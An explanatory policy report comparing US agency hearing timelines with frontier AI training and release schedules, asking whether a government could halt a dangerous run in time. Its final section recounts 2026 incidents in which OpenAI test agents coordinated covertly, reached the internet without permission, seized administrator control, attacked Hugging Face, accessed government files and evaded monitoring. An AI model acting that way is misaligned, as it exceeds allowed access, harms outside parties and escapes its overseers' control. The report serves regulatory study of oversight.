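# Administrative hearing timelines and the length of frontier AI training runs

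## What a hearing before a halt is, and how long agency hearings usually take

A training run for a leading AI model lasts about three months, while a contested case before a US federal agency often lasts more than a year. If a government must hold a hearing before it stops a run, the run may be over before the hearing is finished.

A training run is the continuous period of computation in which a developer sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The developer first pretrains the model on a very large body of data. Post-training follows and includes reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards the model for good results. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and some laws define them by a threshold of training computation.

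A halt is a binding government order to stop or restrict the training, internal use or release of an AI model. Internal use is the developer's own use of a model before, or without, public release. A prior hearing lets the developer make its case before the halt takes effect. A post-halt hearing takes place after the halt is in force and decides whether it will remain so. Both exist because officials make mistakes and the developer often knows facts that they don't. A prior hearing can catch a mistake before the developer loses its training run, but the danger that the halt is meant to address continues during the hearing.

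### The steps of a formal adjudication

Formal adjudication, the fullest hearing that a US agency holds, is a trial-type proceeding with evidence, witnesses and a decision on the record. *Improving Timeliness in Agency Adjudication* (Graboyes and Selin, 2023), a study for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS, the federal body that advises agencies on procedure), describes three stages that many programmes share. Agency staff first handle the matter as office work. A judge or similar official then holds a trial-like hearing, and a senior official or board reviews the result.

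The trial-like part starts when the agency sends the company a notice that sets out the facts, the legal basis and the date of the hearing. The company files an answer, usually within a few weeks, and whatever it denies becomes an issue for the hearing. In discovery, each side obtains the other's documents and expert reports and questions the other's witnesses under oath. Witnesses then testify and face cross-examination before an administrative law judge (ALJ), an agency employee protected by statute from agency pressure.

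Section 557 of title 5 of the U.S. Code lets the parties submit proposed findings after the hearing. It requires the record to show a ruling on each one and the decision to give reasons on every material issue of fact, law or discretion. The losing party can appeal within the agency and then to a federal court. Managers who want the process to go faster have little leverage over the judge because, as Graboyes and Selin point out, the law forbids an agency to appraise or reward an administrative law judge's performance.

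Section 557 also bars company staff and other interested outsiders from privately discussing the merits with the officials who will decide the case. The ban begins no later than the notice of hearing. It is a sensible rule against backroom influence, but it also prevents a call between the developer's engineers and the deciding official, which would often be the quickest way to settle a technical misunderstanding.

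Discovery and writing take up most of the calendar. Trade cases show this well because the US International Trade Commission (USITC) runs them to a timetable, which patent lawyers regard as fast. The Commission hears complaints under section 337 of the Tariff Act of 1930, mostly about imports that infringe patents. According to a law-firm guide, *Planning for Success in Section 337 Investigations*, it opens a case within 30 days of the complaint, and the evidentiary hearing regularly comes at eight to nine months. The target date for finishing is at 14 to 16 months, five to eight months after the hearing. An article in the trade publication ip fray, *Patent-related complaints continue to dominate USITC Section 337 investigations*, gives slightly longer times, with the hearing at eight to ten months and the final determination at 15 to 18.

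Agencies have lighter procedures. In a paper hearing, the company sends written submissions and an official decides from the file, without live witnesses. In an informal meeting, the company makes its case in person, and the official may decide the same week. Much of government already works this way. ACUS observed in the Federal Register (2024) that in many federal adjudications no constitutional provision, statute, regulation or executive order grants a right to an evidentiary hearing. Its examples include decisions on licences, permits and national security.

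### When the hearing must come first

The *Administrative Procedure Act* of 1946 sets the general rules for federal agencies, but other statutes determine which cases need a trial-type hearing. Section 554 applies when one of those statutes requires a decision "on the record after opportunity for an agency hearing"; section 556 then governs the hearing and section 557 the decision. Congress has required such hearings even in fairly minor areas of law. Graboyes and Selin note that before the Small Business Administration suspends or revokes the authority of a small business lending company, it must order the company to show cause and set a hearing before an administrative law judge under all three sections. A statute that let an agency halt a training run but did not mention hearings would probably allow a much shorter process, although courts have differed over how explicit the wording has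 to be.

Section 558(c) of title 5 of the U.S. Code requires an agency to give a licence holder written notice of the facts and a chance "to demonstrate or achieve compliance" before it opens proceedings to withdraw, suspend, revoke or annul the licence. This step adds time to the process. The agency can skip it if the holder acted wilfully or if "public health, interest, or safety requires otherwise", but it must still hold any hearing that another statute requires before revocation.

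Under the same section, if the holder of a licence for a continuing activity applies in good time to renew it, the old licence does not expire until the agency has finally decided on the application. If a law made developers renew a training licence every year, an agency with doubts could not simply let the licence lapse, because the developer could go on training until the agency decided. A newcomer without a licence would have to wait for the agency's decision before training. Section 557 also favours the agency over newcomers by letting it skip the preliminary decision on an initial licence when timely action "imperatively and unavoidably" requires that. The section does not extend this shortcut to revocations.

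Behind the statutes stands the Constitution, which forbids the federal government to take life, liberty or property without due process of law. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) the Supreme Court had to decide whether the government could stop a man's disability benefits before it gave him an evidentiary hearing. It held that the government could, and it set out three factors that courts still weigh:

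1. the private interest that the government's action affects;
2. the risk that the existing procedure leads to a wrong decision, and how far more procedure would reduce that risk;
3. the government's interest, including the cost and burden of the extra procedure.

Under the first factor, a halt puts a lot of money at stake. A stopped run leaves expensive computers idle, and the developer may lose its lead over a competitor, which no later ruling can restore. The second factor depends on the evidence. A developer may have little to add about whether an agent broke into an outside network, but a lot about whether a test score shows a dangerous ability. The third factor weighs more heavily when the harm is larger or closer. The test therefore gives no single answer for AI, and a two-week halt might pass it where an indefinite one would fail.

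Under an older line of cases, the government can act before holding a hearing in some emergencies. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), city officials demanded that a cold-storage company hand over poultry they considered putrid so they could destroy it without a prior hearing. The Supreme Court upheld the city's power to do so because spoiled food endangered the public and the owner could sue afterwards if the officials were wrong.

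*Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981) concerned a federal law that let inspectors order a surface mine to stop at once if they found an imminent danger to public health or safety, or a significant and imminent environmental harm. The Court upheld these orders too, relying on the need for speed, the law's specific standards and the mine operator's ability to seek review soon afterwards.

The Constitution does not require a prior hearing when the danger is urgent and a hearing follows promptly. Congress can still require one, and the government must have grounds for claiming urgency that will hold up in court later. An inspector could cite the smell of spoiled poultry, but an AI regulator may have only disputed test results, which makes a false alarm more likely and a prior hearing more valuable.

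### How long agency cases last

No overall figure exists for the length of American agency cases. Graboyes and Selin found "little systematic study across time and agencies" of what causes delays. Their article *Improving Timeliness in Agency Adjudication* (The Regulatory Review, 2024) explains that times differ even within one programme, depending on the nature, source and volume of the evidence, the agency's part in gathering it, and the sophistication of the parties. A dispute with a frontier developer would involve a large volume of technical evidence and very well-resourced lawyers, so there is little reason to expect it to be among the shorter cases.

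The table below includes figures from three agencies that hold trial-type hearings. The USITC's figures, for trade cases, come from its *Average Length of Investigations by Fiscal Year* (2026). The Labor Department's come from its Office of Administrative Law Judges' *Quarterly Report on Case Inventory for 4th Quarter FY 2025* (2025). The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which decides disputes between employers, workers and unions, gives its figures in its *Performance and Accountability Report* (2025). The last two rows are deadlines that Graboyes and Selin report.

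| Cases | Period | Length | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade cases decided on the merits, fiscal 2025 | Whole investigation | 16.3 months | Mean |
| All completed trade cases, fiscal 2025 | Whole investigation | 14.29 months | Mean |
| Labor Department, whistleblower complaints, fiscal 2025 | Docketing to disposition | 10 months | Median |
| Labor Department, black lung benefits, fiscal 2025 | Docketing to disposition | 23 months | Median |
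| Labor Department, temporary foreign labour certification, fiscal 2025 | Docketing to disposition | 1 month | Median |
| NLRB, cases pending at the end of fiscal 2025 | Age so far, at the Board | 245 days | Median |
| Merit Systems Protection Board, discrimination cases | Time allowed for decision | 120 days | Legal deadline |
| Certain Medicare appeals | Time allowed for decision | 90 days | Legal deadline |

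The trade cases are the closest comparison to a contested halt, because well-funded companies fight over technology and a loss can shut a product out of the market. Their lengths vary widely around the mean. Of the 28 cases that the USITC decided on the merits in fiscal 2025, the shortest took 3.9 months and the longest took 30.8. The Commission decided about 400 cases on the merits from fiscal 2006 to fiscal 2025. None took less than three months except in 2012, when the fastest took 2.6.

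The Labor Department's medians look shorter, partly because they cover only one stage. A whistleblower complaint has usually been investigated before it reaches the judges, and a review board may take it up afterward. The medians also count every disposition, including settlements and dismissals. Cases also spend some of the time waiting. For black lung claims (miners' claims for lung disease), the median is 23 months from docketing but 14 months from the day a judge gets the case. On September 30, 2025, the department's Office of Administrative Law Judges had 620 cases still undecided more than a year after the record closed, up from 288 at the end of 2023.

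Deciding cases on paper, without witnesses, saves time only if someone is free to read the files. The one-month row covers appeals by employers who want to hire temporary foreign workers, which the judge decides mostly from the existing file. Appeals over permanent foreign workers are also largely paper cases, but their median was 15 months in fiscal 2025 and 53 months in fiscal 2021.

A board also cannot decide cases if it loses its quorum, the minimum number of members needed for a lawful decision. The NLRB lost its quorum at the end of January 2025 and could issue no decisions in pending cases for nearly three-quarters of the fiscal year. It published no decisions in five of the months from January to July, compared with four such months from December 1935 to December 2024, according to Brookings' *Tracking National Labor Relations Board actions through its administrative data* (2025).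 The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, had no quorum from January 2017 to March 2022, and thousands of petitions piled up.

The NLRB can seek a faster order by asking a federal court for an injunction while a case is pending, under section 10(j) of its statute. In fiscal 2025 the agency authorised twelve such requests, five of them without a quorum. The company still gets a hearing before a judge, but a much shorter one.

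Statutory deadlines are weaker evidence of how long hearings take than any of these statistics. Medicare appeals had a backlog of several hundred thousand cases despite the 90-day limit, and a court imposed a timetable on the health department only after hospitals sued. ACUS has long advised Congress against setting such limits in ordinary cases and prefers that agencies set their own. In December 2023 it recommended remedies for delay that include time goals for each step, summary judgment and expedited procedures, and warned that judicial review may add more time.

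### The warning-time test

Whether any of this is too slow depends on how much notice the government gets. Warning time is the time between the first evidence of a danger that a regulator could act on and the harm itself. A prior hearing is in time only if

days to open the case + days to decide it + days to secure compliance < warning time.

The opening stage includes any notice-and-cure period. The deciding stage runs from the formal notice to an order with legal force, and includes an appeal within the agency if the order cannot take effect until the appeal ends. Stopping a run in a data centre may take only hours, but legal rules can delay compliance. A court may suspend an order during its review, and in trade cases the losing importer can generally keep importing under bond for up to 60 days while the President reviews the Commission's order.

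An agency that plans around its median case will be late in about half of its cases. The agency needs to know how many cases finish within the warning time, and the spread of case lengths, like the one for the trade cases, shows this better than the mean of 16.3 months.

The three terms don't include the time before anyone detects the danger. In a hypothetical case, a model acquires a dangerous ability on day 20 of a 90-day run, the developer's tests reveal it on day 50, the regulator hears of it on day 60, and the harm would occur on day 90. The danger has existed for 40 days before the regulator can act, and the warning time is 30 days. If opening the case takes five days and compliance takes three, fewer than 22 days remain for the hearing and the decision. Among the medians above, only the Labor Department's one-month reviews of temporary labour certifications come near that.

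## How long a frontier training run lasts and how soon the model reaches users

The 90-day run in that hypothetical case is close in length to the largest real runs whose length is known. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI models, lists training times for more than a hundred notable models published since 2010. The table shows ten of the language models on that list.

| Model | Developer | Published | Training time (days) | Computation (10²⁴ operations) |
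|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 15 | 0.31 |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 64 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 95 | 21 |
| Falcon-180B | Technology Innovation Institute | September 2023 | 180 | 3.8 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | December 2023 | 100 | 50 |
| Mistral Large | Mistral AI | February 2024 | 104 | 11 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | NVIDIA | June 2024 | 92 | 18 |
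| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | July 2024 | 89 | 38 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 90 | 350 |
| EXAONE 4.0 (32B) | LG AI Research | July 2025 | 133 | 2.7 |

Every model in the table is more than a year old, and newer ones have overtaken them all. The only six models on Epoch's list that used more than 10²⁵ operations trained for 89 to 104 days. Falcon-180B and EXAONE 4.0 trained for longer but used far less computation. Grok 3 used about 17 times as much computation as GPT-4 in slightly less time, so xAI must have used more and faster chips.

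Outsiders can't check whether three months is still typical because the developers of the leading closed models, who keep the weights (the trained parameters) private, have published no run lengths for their 2026 models. *Research and Development*, a chapter in a report from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the companies that no longer disclose training duration for some of their most resource-intensive systems. OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra, its flagship of September 2026, came from its largest run so far, on more than 100,000 chips in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The number of chips alone isn't enough to work out how many days the run took.

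A regulator with only public information would not know when a run had begun or when it would end. The three-month estimate comes from older models and may be too low if runs have kept getting longer.

### The nine-month limit

Epoch AI finds that training runs for notable models, excluding those fine-tuned from an existing model, have lengthened by a factor of about 1.2 per year since 2010. Runs for frontier language models have lengthened faster. Epoch AI looked at models released after 2020 that ranked among the five largest by computation at release. For the 38 with an estimated duration, training time grew by a factor of about 1.4 per year (90% confidence interval 1.3 to 1.5).

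If a run like Grok 3's had lengthened at that rate since February 2025, it would take about 160 days by November 2026. The six largest runs in the table show little such growth, staying at about three months from 2023 to early 2025. Much of the measured increase probably comes from before 2023, when GPT-3 took 15 days and PaLM took 64.

Epoch also argues that very long runs do not pay. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed deadline. If it starts now, it gets more days of training. If it waits, it can buy better chips and use better algorithms, so each day of training achieves more. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, turned this trade-off into a formula. Let S be the start, T the deadline, and g the yearly growth rate of chips and algorithms together. The useful computation that a dollar buys by the deadline is proportional to

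e^(gS) × (T − S).

A later start raises the first factor and lowers the second. The product is largest when the run lasts 1/g years.

Epoch's newer estimates are that hardware gets 1.35 times better per dollar each year and algorithms get 3 times better. The natural logarithms of these numbers, 0.30 and 1.10, add up to a g of 1.40, so the longest worthwhile run is 1/1.40 of a year, or 8.6 months. At this pace, waiting a month makes each later day of training about 12% more productive. A developer planning a twelve-month run gains by waiting, because it loses only about 8% of its training time, but one planning a six-month run would lose about 17% and should start at once.

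The 8.6-month estimate has a wide 90% interval, from 6.1 to 14.2 months. If training runs keep getting 1.4 times longer each year, Epoch expects them to reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

The 8.6-month estimate replaced an earlier limit of 14 to 15 months. Sevilla and colleagues had calculated that limit, 1.22 years, from growth rates of 0.281 for hardware and 0.541 for algorithms. They took the rate for algorithms from research on computer vision and warned that some algorithms had improved faster since then. Nearly all of the reduction comes from the higher estimate for algorithms.

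The result depends a lot on what the calculation includes. Sevilla and colleagues got 3.6 years when better hardware was the only reason to wait. They got 6.5 months when they added better algorithms and growing budgets, so that a developer who waits also has more money to spend. In May 2026 they added a case in which the developer buys new chips during the run, which gave 10.2 months. Epoch's newer estimate leaves out growing budgets because Epoch expects developers to be able to add chips partway through.

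Developers may not decide this way. New chips arrive in generations, so a developer that waits a month often gets the same hardware. Many developers rent their chips, and the formula does not fit a renter who needs only a small part of the available capacity. A developer that fears a rival's release may also end its run early. The estimate is more useful as a rough upper limit than as a forecast.

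Even a run of this maximum length would last about half as long as the USITC's average contested trade case, and a regulator would rarely have grounds to open a case on the first day of the run.

### What a halt on "the run" would cover

A law or order that halts "the training run" has to define it, which is harder than it sounds because final runs account for only a small part of what developers spend on computing for research. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates the share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, or about $500 million out of $5 billion. For the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they went public, the shares were 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, and unreleased models.

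These are rough estimates of spending at three companies, so the share of computation may differ. Even so, a dangerous ability could first appear in one of the experiments, which an order naming only the final run would not cover.

The end of the run is also unclear. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, describes "substantial post-training and fine-tuning" after pretraining. At this stage the developer is still changing the model's parameters, and the model may gain dangerous skills. Reinforcement learning alone can also take a long time. The longest run on Epoch's list is OpenAI Five, a 2019 game-playing system that OpenAI trained this way for 296 days. If a law covered only pretraining, the agency would lose its power to halt the work while the model was still changing.

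One trained model can become several products. Anthropic (2026) describes Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as two configurations of one new model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the company did the same with Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Fable is broadly available and has filters that block high-risk hacking requests and most biology research. Organisations can apply for access to Mythos. An order naming only Mythos 5.2 would leave the same underlying model in use as Fable 5.2.

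Updates raise a similar problem. OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and five successors (GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.3 Codex, 5.4 and 5.5) over the next 37 weeks, the last by April 23, 2026, according to Epoch AI's list of release dates. In *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates*, Goldman (2026) writes that models increasingly evolve through continuous, incremental updates. If some of these releases share a base model, a regulator would have had no new pretraining run to halt for those updates.

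Developers also save copies of a model, which Anthropic calls snapshots, at various points during training. In principle, a developer that stops a run can resume it later from the last copy, so a short halt delays the run but does not destroy the computation already done. The saved copy is also a working model, which employees could keep using if an order stopped only training.

### From the end of training to the first users

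Weeks or months often pass between the end of training and a model's public announcement, as Epoch AI notes in its work on the lifespan of AI chips. In late March 2026, OpenAI had reportedly finished pretraining a model codenamed Spud and expected to have a "very strong model" in a few weeks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally*. If Spud became GPT-5.5, which came out on April 23, post-training and testing took about a month or slightly longer.

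Developers rarely publish the date training ended, but other dates show how long some models existed before release. Several come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen, who had an AI model compile testing periods from public documents and then spot-checked the results. For GPT-6 Astra, the earlier date is when Axios published *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), which reported that OpenAI was pausing parts of its work on the model. The remaining dates come from Epoch's model list and Anthropic's system card.

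| Model | Earlier step | Release | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | Publication, December 20, 2024 | April 16, 2025 | 117 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Outside testers receive a version, July 10, 2025 | August 7, 2025 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | Outside testers receive a version, September 22, 2025 | September 29, 2025 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | Outside testing begins, November 13, 2025 | November 24, 2025 | 11 |
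| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Internal use begins, February 24, 2026 | April 7, 2026, to selected partners | 42 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Report of a partial pause, August 10, 2026 | September 3, 2026, first to selected organisations | 24 |

Employees may use a model for weeks before anyone outside the company does. Early in the training of Mythos Preview, Anthropic saw signs that the model would be very capable. For the first time, it held a 24-hour internal review before letting employees use an early version widely. It wanted some assurance that the model would not damage the company's own systems, and the model passed the review.

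According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic acknowledged that the most concerning behaviours emerged only after the review, during monitored internal use. A regulator relying on the review would have had no reason to act until internal use had already begun. For Astra, OpenAI added a similar check, an alignment evaluation that can block internal use.

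Outside tests are another likely source of evidence, but they often come very late. miclchen reports that METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, worked on GPT-5 for three weeks and shared preliminary results on August 1, 2025, six days before release. The UK's AI Security Institute had three working days to test Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. Another tester, Apollo Research, gave no formal assessment of that model because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long.

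OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 about seven months before its launch in March 2023, though the experts may have gotten access to the model later. Many developers don't publish their testing periods, so these examples may not be typical. Still, if METR had found something alarming in GPT-5 and a regulator had learned of it on August 1, even the fastest agency hearings would have been too slow to prevent the release.

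A staged release gives a regulator more time. Anthropic first offered Mythos Preview to a small group of partners for defensive security work, and OpenAI gave Astra to a limited set of organisations before opening it to others. If the first users discover a danger, the regulator can still stop the wider release. The developer can also withdraw the model from the first group, because the model runs on computers the developer controls.

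The developer cannot do this after it publishes the weights. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* explains that anyone can download, run and build on such models. An order can stop the developer from distributing more copies, but it cannot recall those already downloaded. A halt must therefore come before the weights go online to be fully effective. The danger is real. In October 2026, Epoch reported that GLM 5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes.

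Open models also limit what a halt on a closed model can achieve. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. A halt of more than four months might therefore hold back one company's model while a roughly equal one became free to download. The four-month figure is for general capability, and the gap for a particular dangerous skill could be longer or shorter. Several of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies, which a US agency would find hard to stop.

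The same index shows how quickly a delayed model loses its lead. Epoch AI reports that GPT-4 held first place for about a year after its release in March 2023, and that the next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and June 2026. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports a median lead of about seven weeks.

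Some of these changes may be measurement error. Epoch gives GPT-5.5 Pro a score of 161.3 and Claude Fable 5 a score of 161.0, each with an uncertainty of several points. Even so, the pace explains why a developer would fight a short halt, since 30 days is more than half of the median stay at the top. It also weakens the case for a long prior hearing. A hearing as long as the average trade case would last about ten times the median stay. If the model remained available in the meantime, its developer would probably have replaced it before the final order.

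### An illustration: release on day 120

In a hypothetical case, a developer pretrains a model for 90 days, spends another 30 on post-training and testing, and releases it on day 120. On day 45, a test of a saved copy gives the regulator its first grounds for concern. The warning time before release is 75 days.

If opening the case takes five days and complying takes three, as in the earlier example, fewer than 67 days remain for the hearing and the decision. The fastest of the USITC trade cases counted earlier took 2.6 months, or about 79 days, so it would have ended after the release. The Labor Department's one-month reviews of temporary labour certifications would usually finish in time, but most of those are decided on paper.

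The time a regulator has before release depends on the length of the run and when the first evidence appears. If pretraining took 160 days and everything else stayed the same, the regulator would have 145 days, which is enough for a short hearing but not for the average trade case. If the first evidence came from outside testers six days before release, as it could have with GPT-5, even a paper hearing would be difficult to finish.

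These figures measure the time until release, but employees may start using the model much earlier, and agents have already broken into computer systems during testing. If the developer keeps employees from using the model until pretraining ends on day 90, the regulator has 45 days before internal use begins. If employees have been using a saved copy since day 40, the concern arises too late for a hearing before internal use.

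## Harm during testing and training: the OpenAI agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. A research model that OpenAI had begun training in May or June, and never intended to release, drove most of the attack. A regulator counting the days until release, as in the last example, would therefore have had no release date to use.

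On August 26, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident. The same day, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published their own findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI set the scope of that investigation, which covered almost only July 7 to 13 and excluded how the company detected and responded to the attack. Most dates outside that week therefore come from OpenAI's own account.

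### From the first signs to the attack

The attack lasted from July 11 to July 13. The table compares what OpenAI's staff knew on each date with what a regulator could have learned from public sources.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff knew | What was public | Time from start of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | One team had seen an agent exchanging messages with others, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Nothing | 46 days before |
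| June 27 | A security alert had led staff to a test of hacking skills, which they let continue | Nothing | 14 days before |
| July 5 | Agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service | Nothing | 6 days before |
| July 16 | No known link to its own agents | Someone had attacked Hugging Face | 5 days after |
| July 20 | Its agents had probably carried out the attack | No change | 9 days after |
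| July 21 | The same | OpenAI's agents were involved | 10 days after |
| August 5 | Agents had been exchanging messages in training since May | The same, from OpenAI's conference talk | 25 days after |
| August 26 | Staff had seen signs in late May and June | The same, from OpenAI's report | 46 days after |

Before the attack, a regulator could have learned any of this only from OpenAI, either voluntarily or under a reporting duty like those in some recent bills. Suppose OpenAI had reported each sign on the day its staff saw it. If opening a case took five days and compliance three, as in the earlier examples, the May sign would have left fewer than 38 days for the hearing and the decision. The June alert would have left fewer than six days, and the July 5 incident would have left none.

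Only the sign in May left enough time for something like the Labor Department's one-month reviews, and it was also the weakest evidence. An agent had broken the rules of an exercise, and staff knew of no harm to anyone outside the company. Even a month later, OpenAI's on-call staff, who knew the systems well, decided the test could go on. A prior hearing in June could have finished in time, but the company's lawyers could have made the same case there, and a judge might well have let the test continue.

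The evidence was much stronger by July 5, but OpenAI repaired the service, thought it had fixed the problem, and resumed its hacking tests on July 7. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling the July 5 incident did not realise that agents were communicating with each other or understand what that meant. A regulator that had received both reports might have connected them, or might have missed the link as the company did.

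About 1,200 agents exchanged messages between July 8 and July 13, and METR found that roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI reports that the agents went from running commands on one part of Hugging Face's system to administrator-level control of several groups of servers in under 13 hours. The attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on July 12, for reasons METR could not establish. OpenAI's next security alert came a week later.

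OpenAI says the monitoring system it has since installed would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. METR did not check this claim. If it is right, the company would have had time to switch off the test. A regulator with the same alert could perhaps have held an informal meeting, but would have found it very hard to finish a paper hearing.

### How long detection and investigation took

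OpenAI did not connect the three-day attack to its own agents until nine days after the attack began. On July 17, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. The alert that led OpenAI to discover its role came on July 19 and concerned separate activity inside its own network. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI made the discovery when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

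The victim therefore noticed the attack before the developer did. If Hugging Face had reported it to a regulator at once, the regulator would have known sooner that something was wrong, but it would not have known which model to halt.

A second case took much longer to come to light. On June 18, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on September 10, 84 days after the event, which is almost as long as the 89-day training run of Llama 3.1-405B. Even with the power to order an immediate halt without a hearing, the government would have had no reason to use it during those 84 days.

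Detection was much faster on September 20, when an agent in a training run got past limits on its internet access. OpenAI appears to have paused the same day, although it announced the pause only on September 25. By then it had spent two months tightening its monitoring, so the improvement may be real, but one quick detection is weak evidence of a general change.

Other incidents also surfaced late. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed on September 25 that its agents had exceeded their instructions on federal websites during the summer. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The article also reports that METR and Redwood found weaknesses in OpenAI's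 internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups have not verified this. These figures exclude incidents that nobody has found, so the typical delay is probably longer than the known cases suggest.

After detection, someone still has to establish what happened. The METR and Redwood investigation gives a rough idea of how long that takes when the developer cooperates. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between July 29 and August 16, and published their report four weeks after the first visit began. They made two of the visits because questions remained about the data. They had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of agents' work, far too much to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents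 that METR calls "often-unreliable".

A contested hearing would probably take longer to reach the same point. A regulator deciding on a halt would need to ask whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate and whether its planned repairs would work, and the investigators did not have to judge either question. OpenAI also gave the investigators the records willingly, whereas a company fighting a halt would have reasons to hand over less and to dispute what the records meant.

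The only formal government step on record from those weeks was slower still. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in the week of August 26, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). That was about five weeks after the company publicly admitted its part in the attack. A subpoena only demands evidence, and the attorney general was investigating a past event, so he had less reason to hurry than a regulator trying to stop a run.

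### How quickly OpenAI stopped its own work

OpenAI could act much faster because a company doesn't need a hearing to stop its own work. OpenAI's security alert came at 12:03 UTC on July 19, and staff began shutting down the active tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. By July 20, the company had blocked new runs of the test.

Stopping the model everywhere took longer. OpenAI had shut down all known work with that family of research models by July 23, and it stopped training the model behind the attack on July 25. On July 29 it found and shut down another saved copy from the same family. These dates don't show how much of the time went to deciding and how much to carrying out the decision. Still, they suggest that the three days used for compliance in the earlier examples is reasonable for most of the work but too short to finish it.

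The pauses in training on other models are harder to date. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for release, using the past tense but giving no start date. The largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at that point, 29 days after OpenAI had linked the attack to its agents, while smaller runs continued. OpenAI had a second reason for caution, since it had found on August 7 that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, confirmed that Astra met the company's threshold for such abilities. The July attack alone therefore can't explain the length of the pause.

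The September pause was shorter, at 11 days. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on October 1. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents look for ways out of its test environments, and it fixed the flaws they found. In a formal adjudication, a company usually has a few weeks to answer the notice, so the pause would have ended before the answer was due.

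OpenAI disclosed the restart on October 23. Condon reports that the company had said in September that it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. For the 22 days between the restart and the disclosure, a regulator relying on the company's announcements would have had no reason to think that training had resumed, and might even have delayed its own case because the danger seemed to have stopped.

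The freedom to decide quickly that makes such pauses possible also allowed OpenAI to continue the test on June 27 and to resume testing on July 7. The speed of these pauses is therefore not enough to show that government orders are unnecessary, as some people believe it does. OpenAI has since changed its internal rule. If its monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the company now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Staff who cannot reach a firm conclusion must therefore stop, whereas in June the test continued.

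### Whether worse harms would allow more time

The known harms fell far short of a catastrophe. Agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained some internal data, according to OpenAI, which reports no effect on its own customers' data. In the federal cases that Condon describes, the agents do not appear to have disclosed any non-public information. The incidents show how fast agents can break into computer systems, but they provide much less evidence about how long a model would need to cause deaths or lasting damage to infrastructure.

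A larger harm might take longer because it needs more steps, some of them in the physical world. A regulator would then have more warning time, and each step would be another chance for someone to notice. But an attack on a hospital network could use the same skills as the attack on Hugging Face and move just as fast. The three-day attack is therefore a reasonable guide to how quickly similar attacks could happen, but not to the speed of most other harms.

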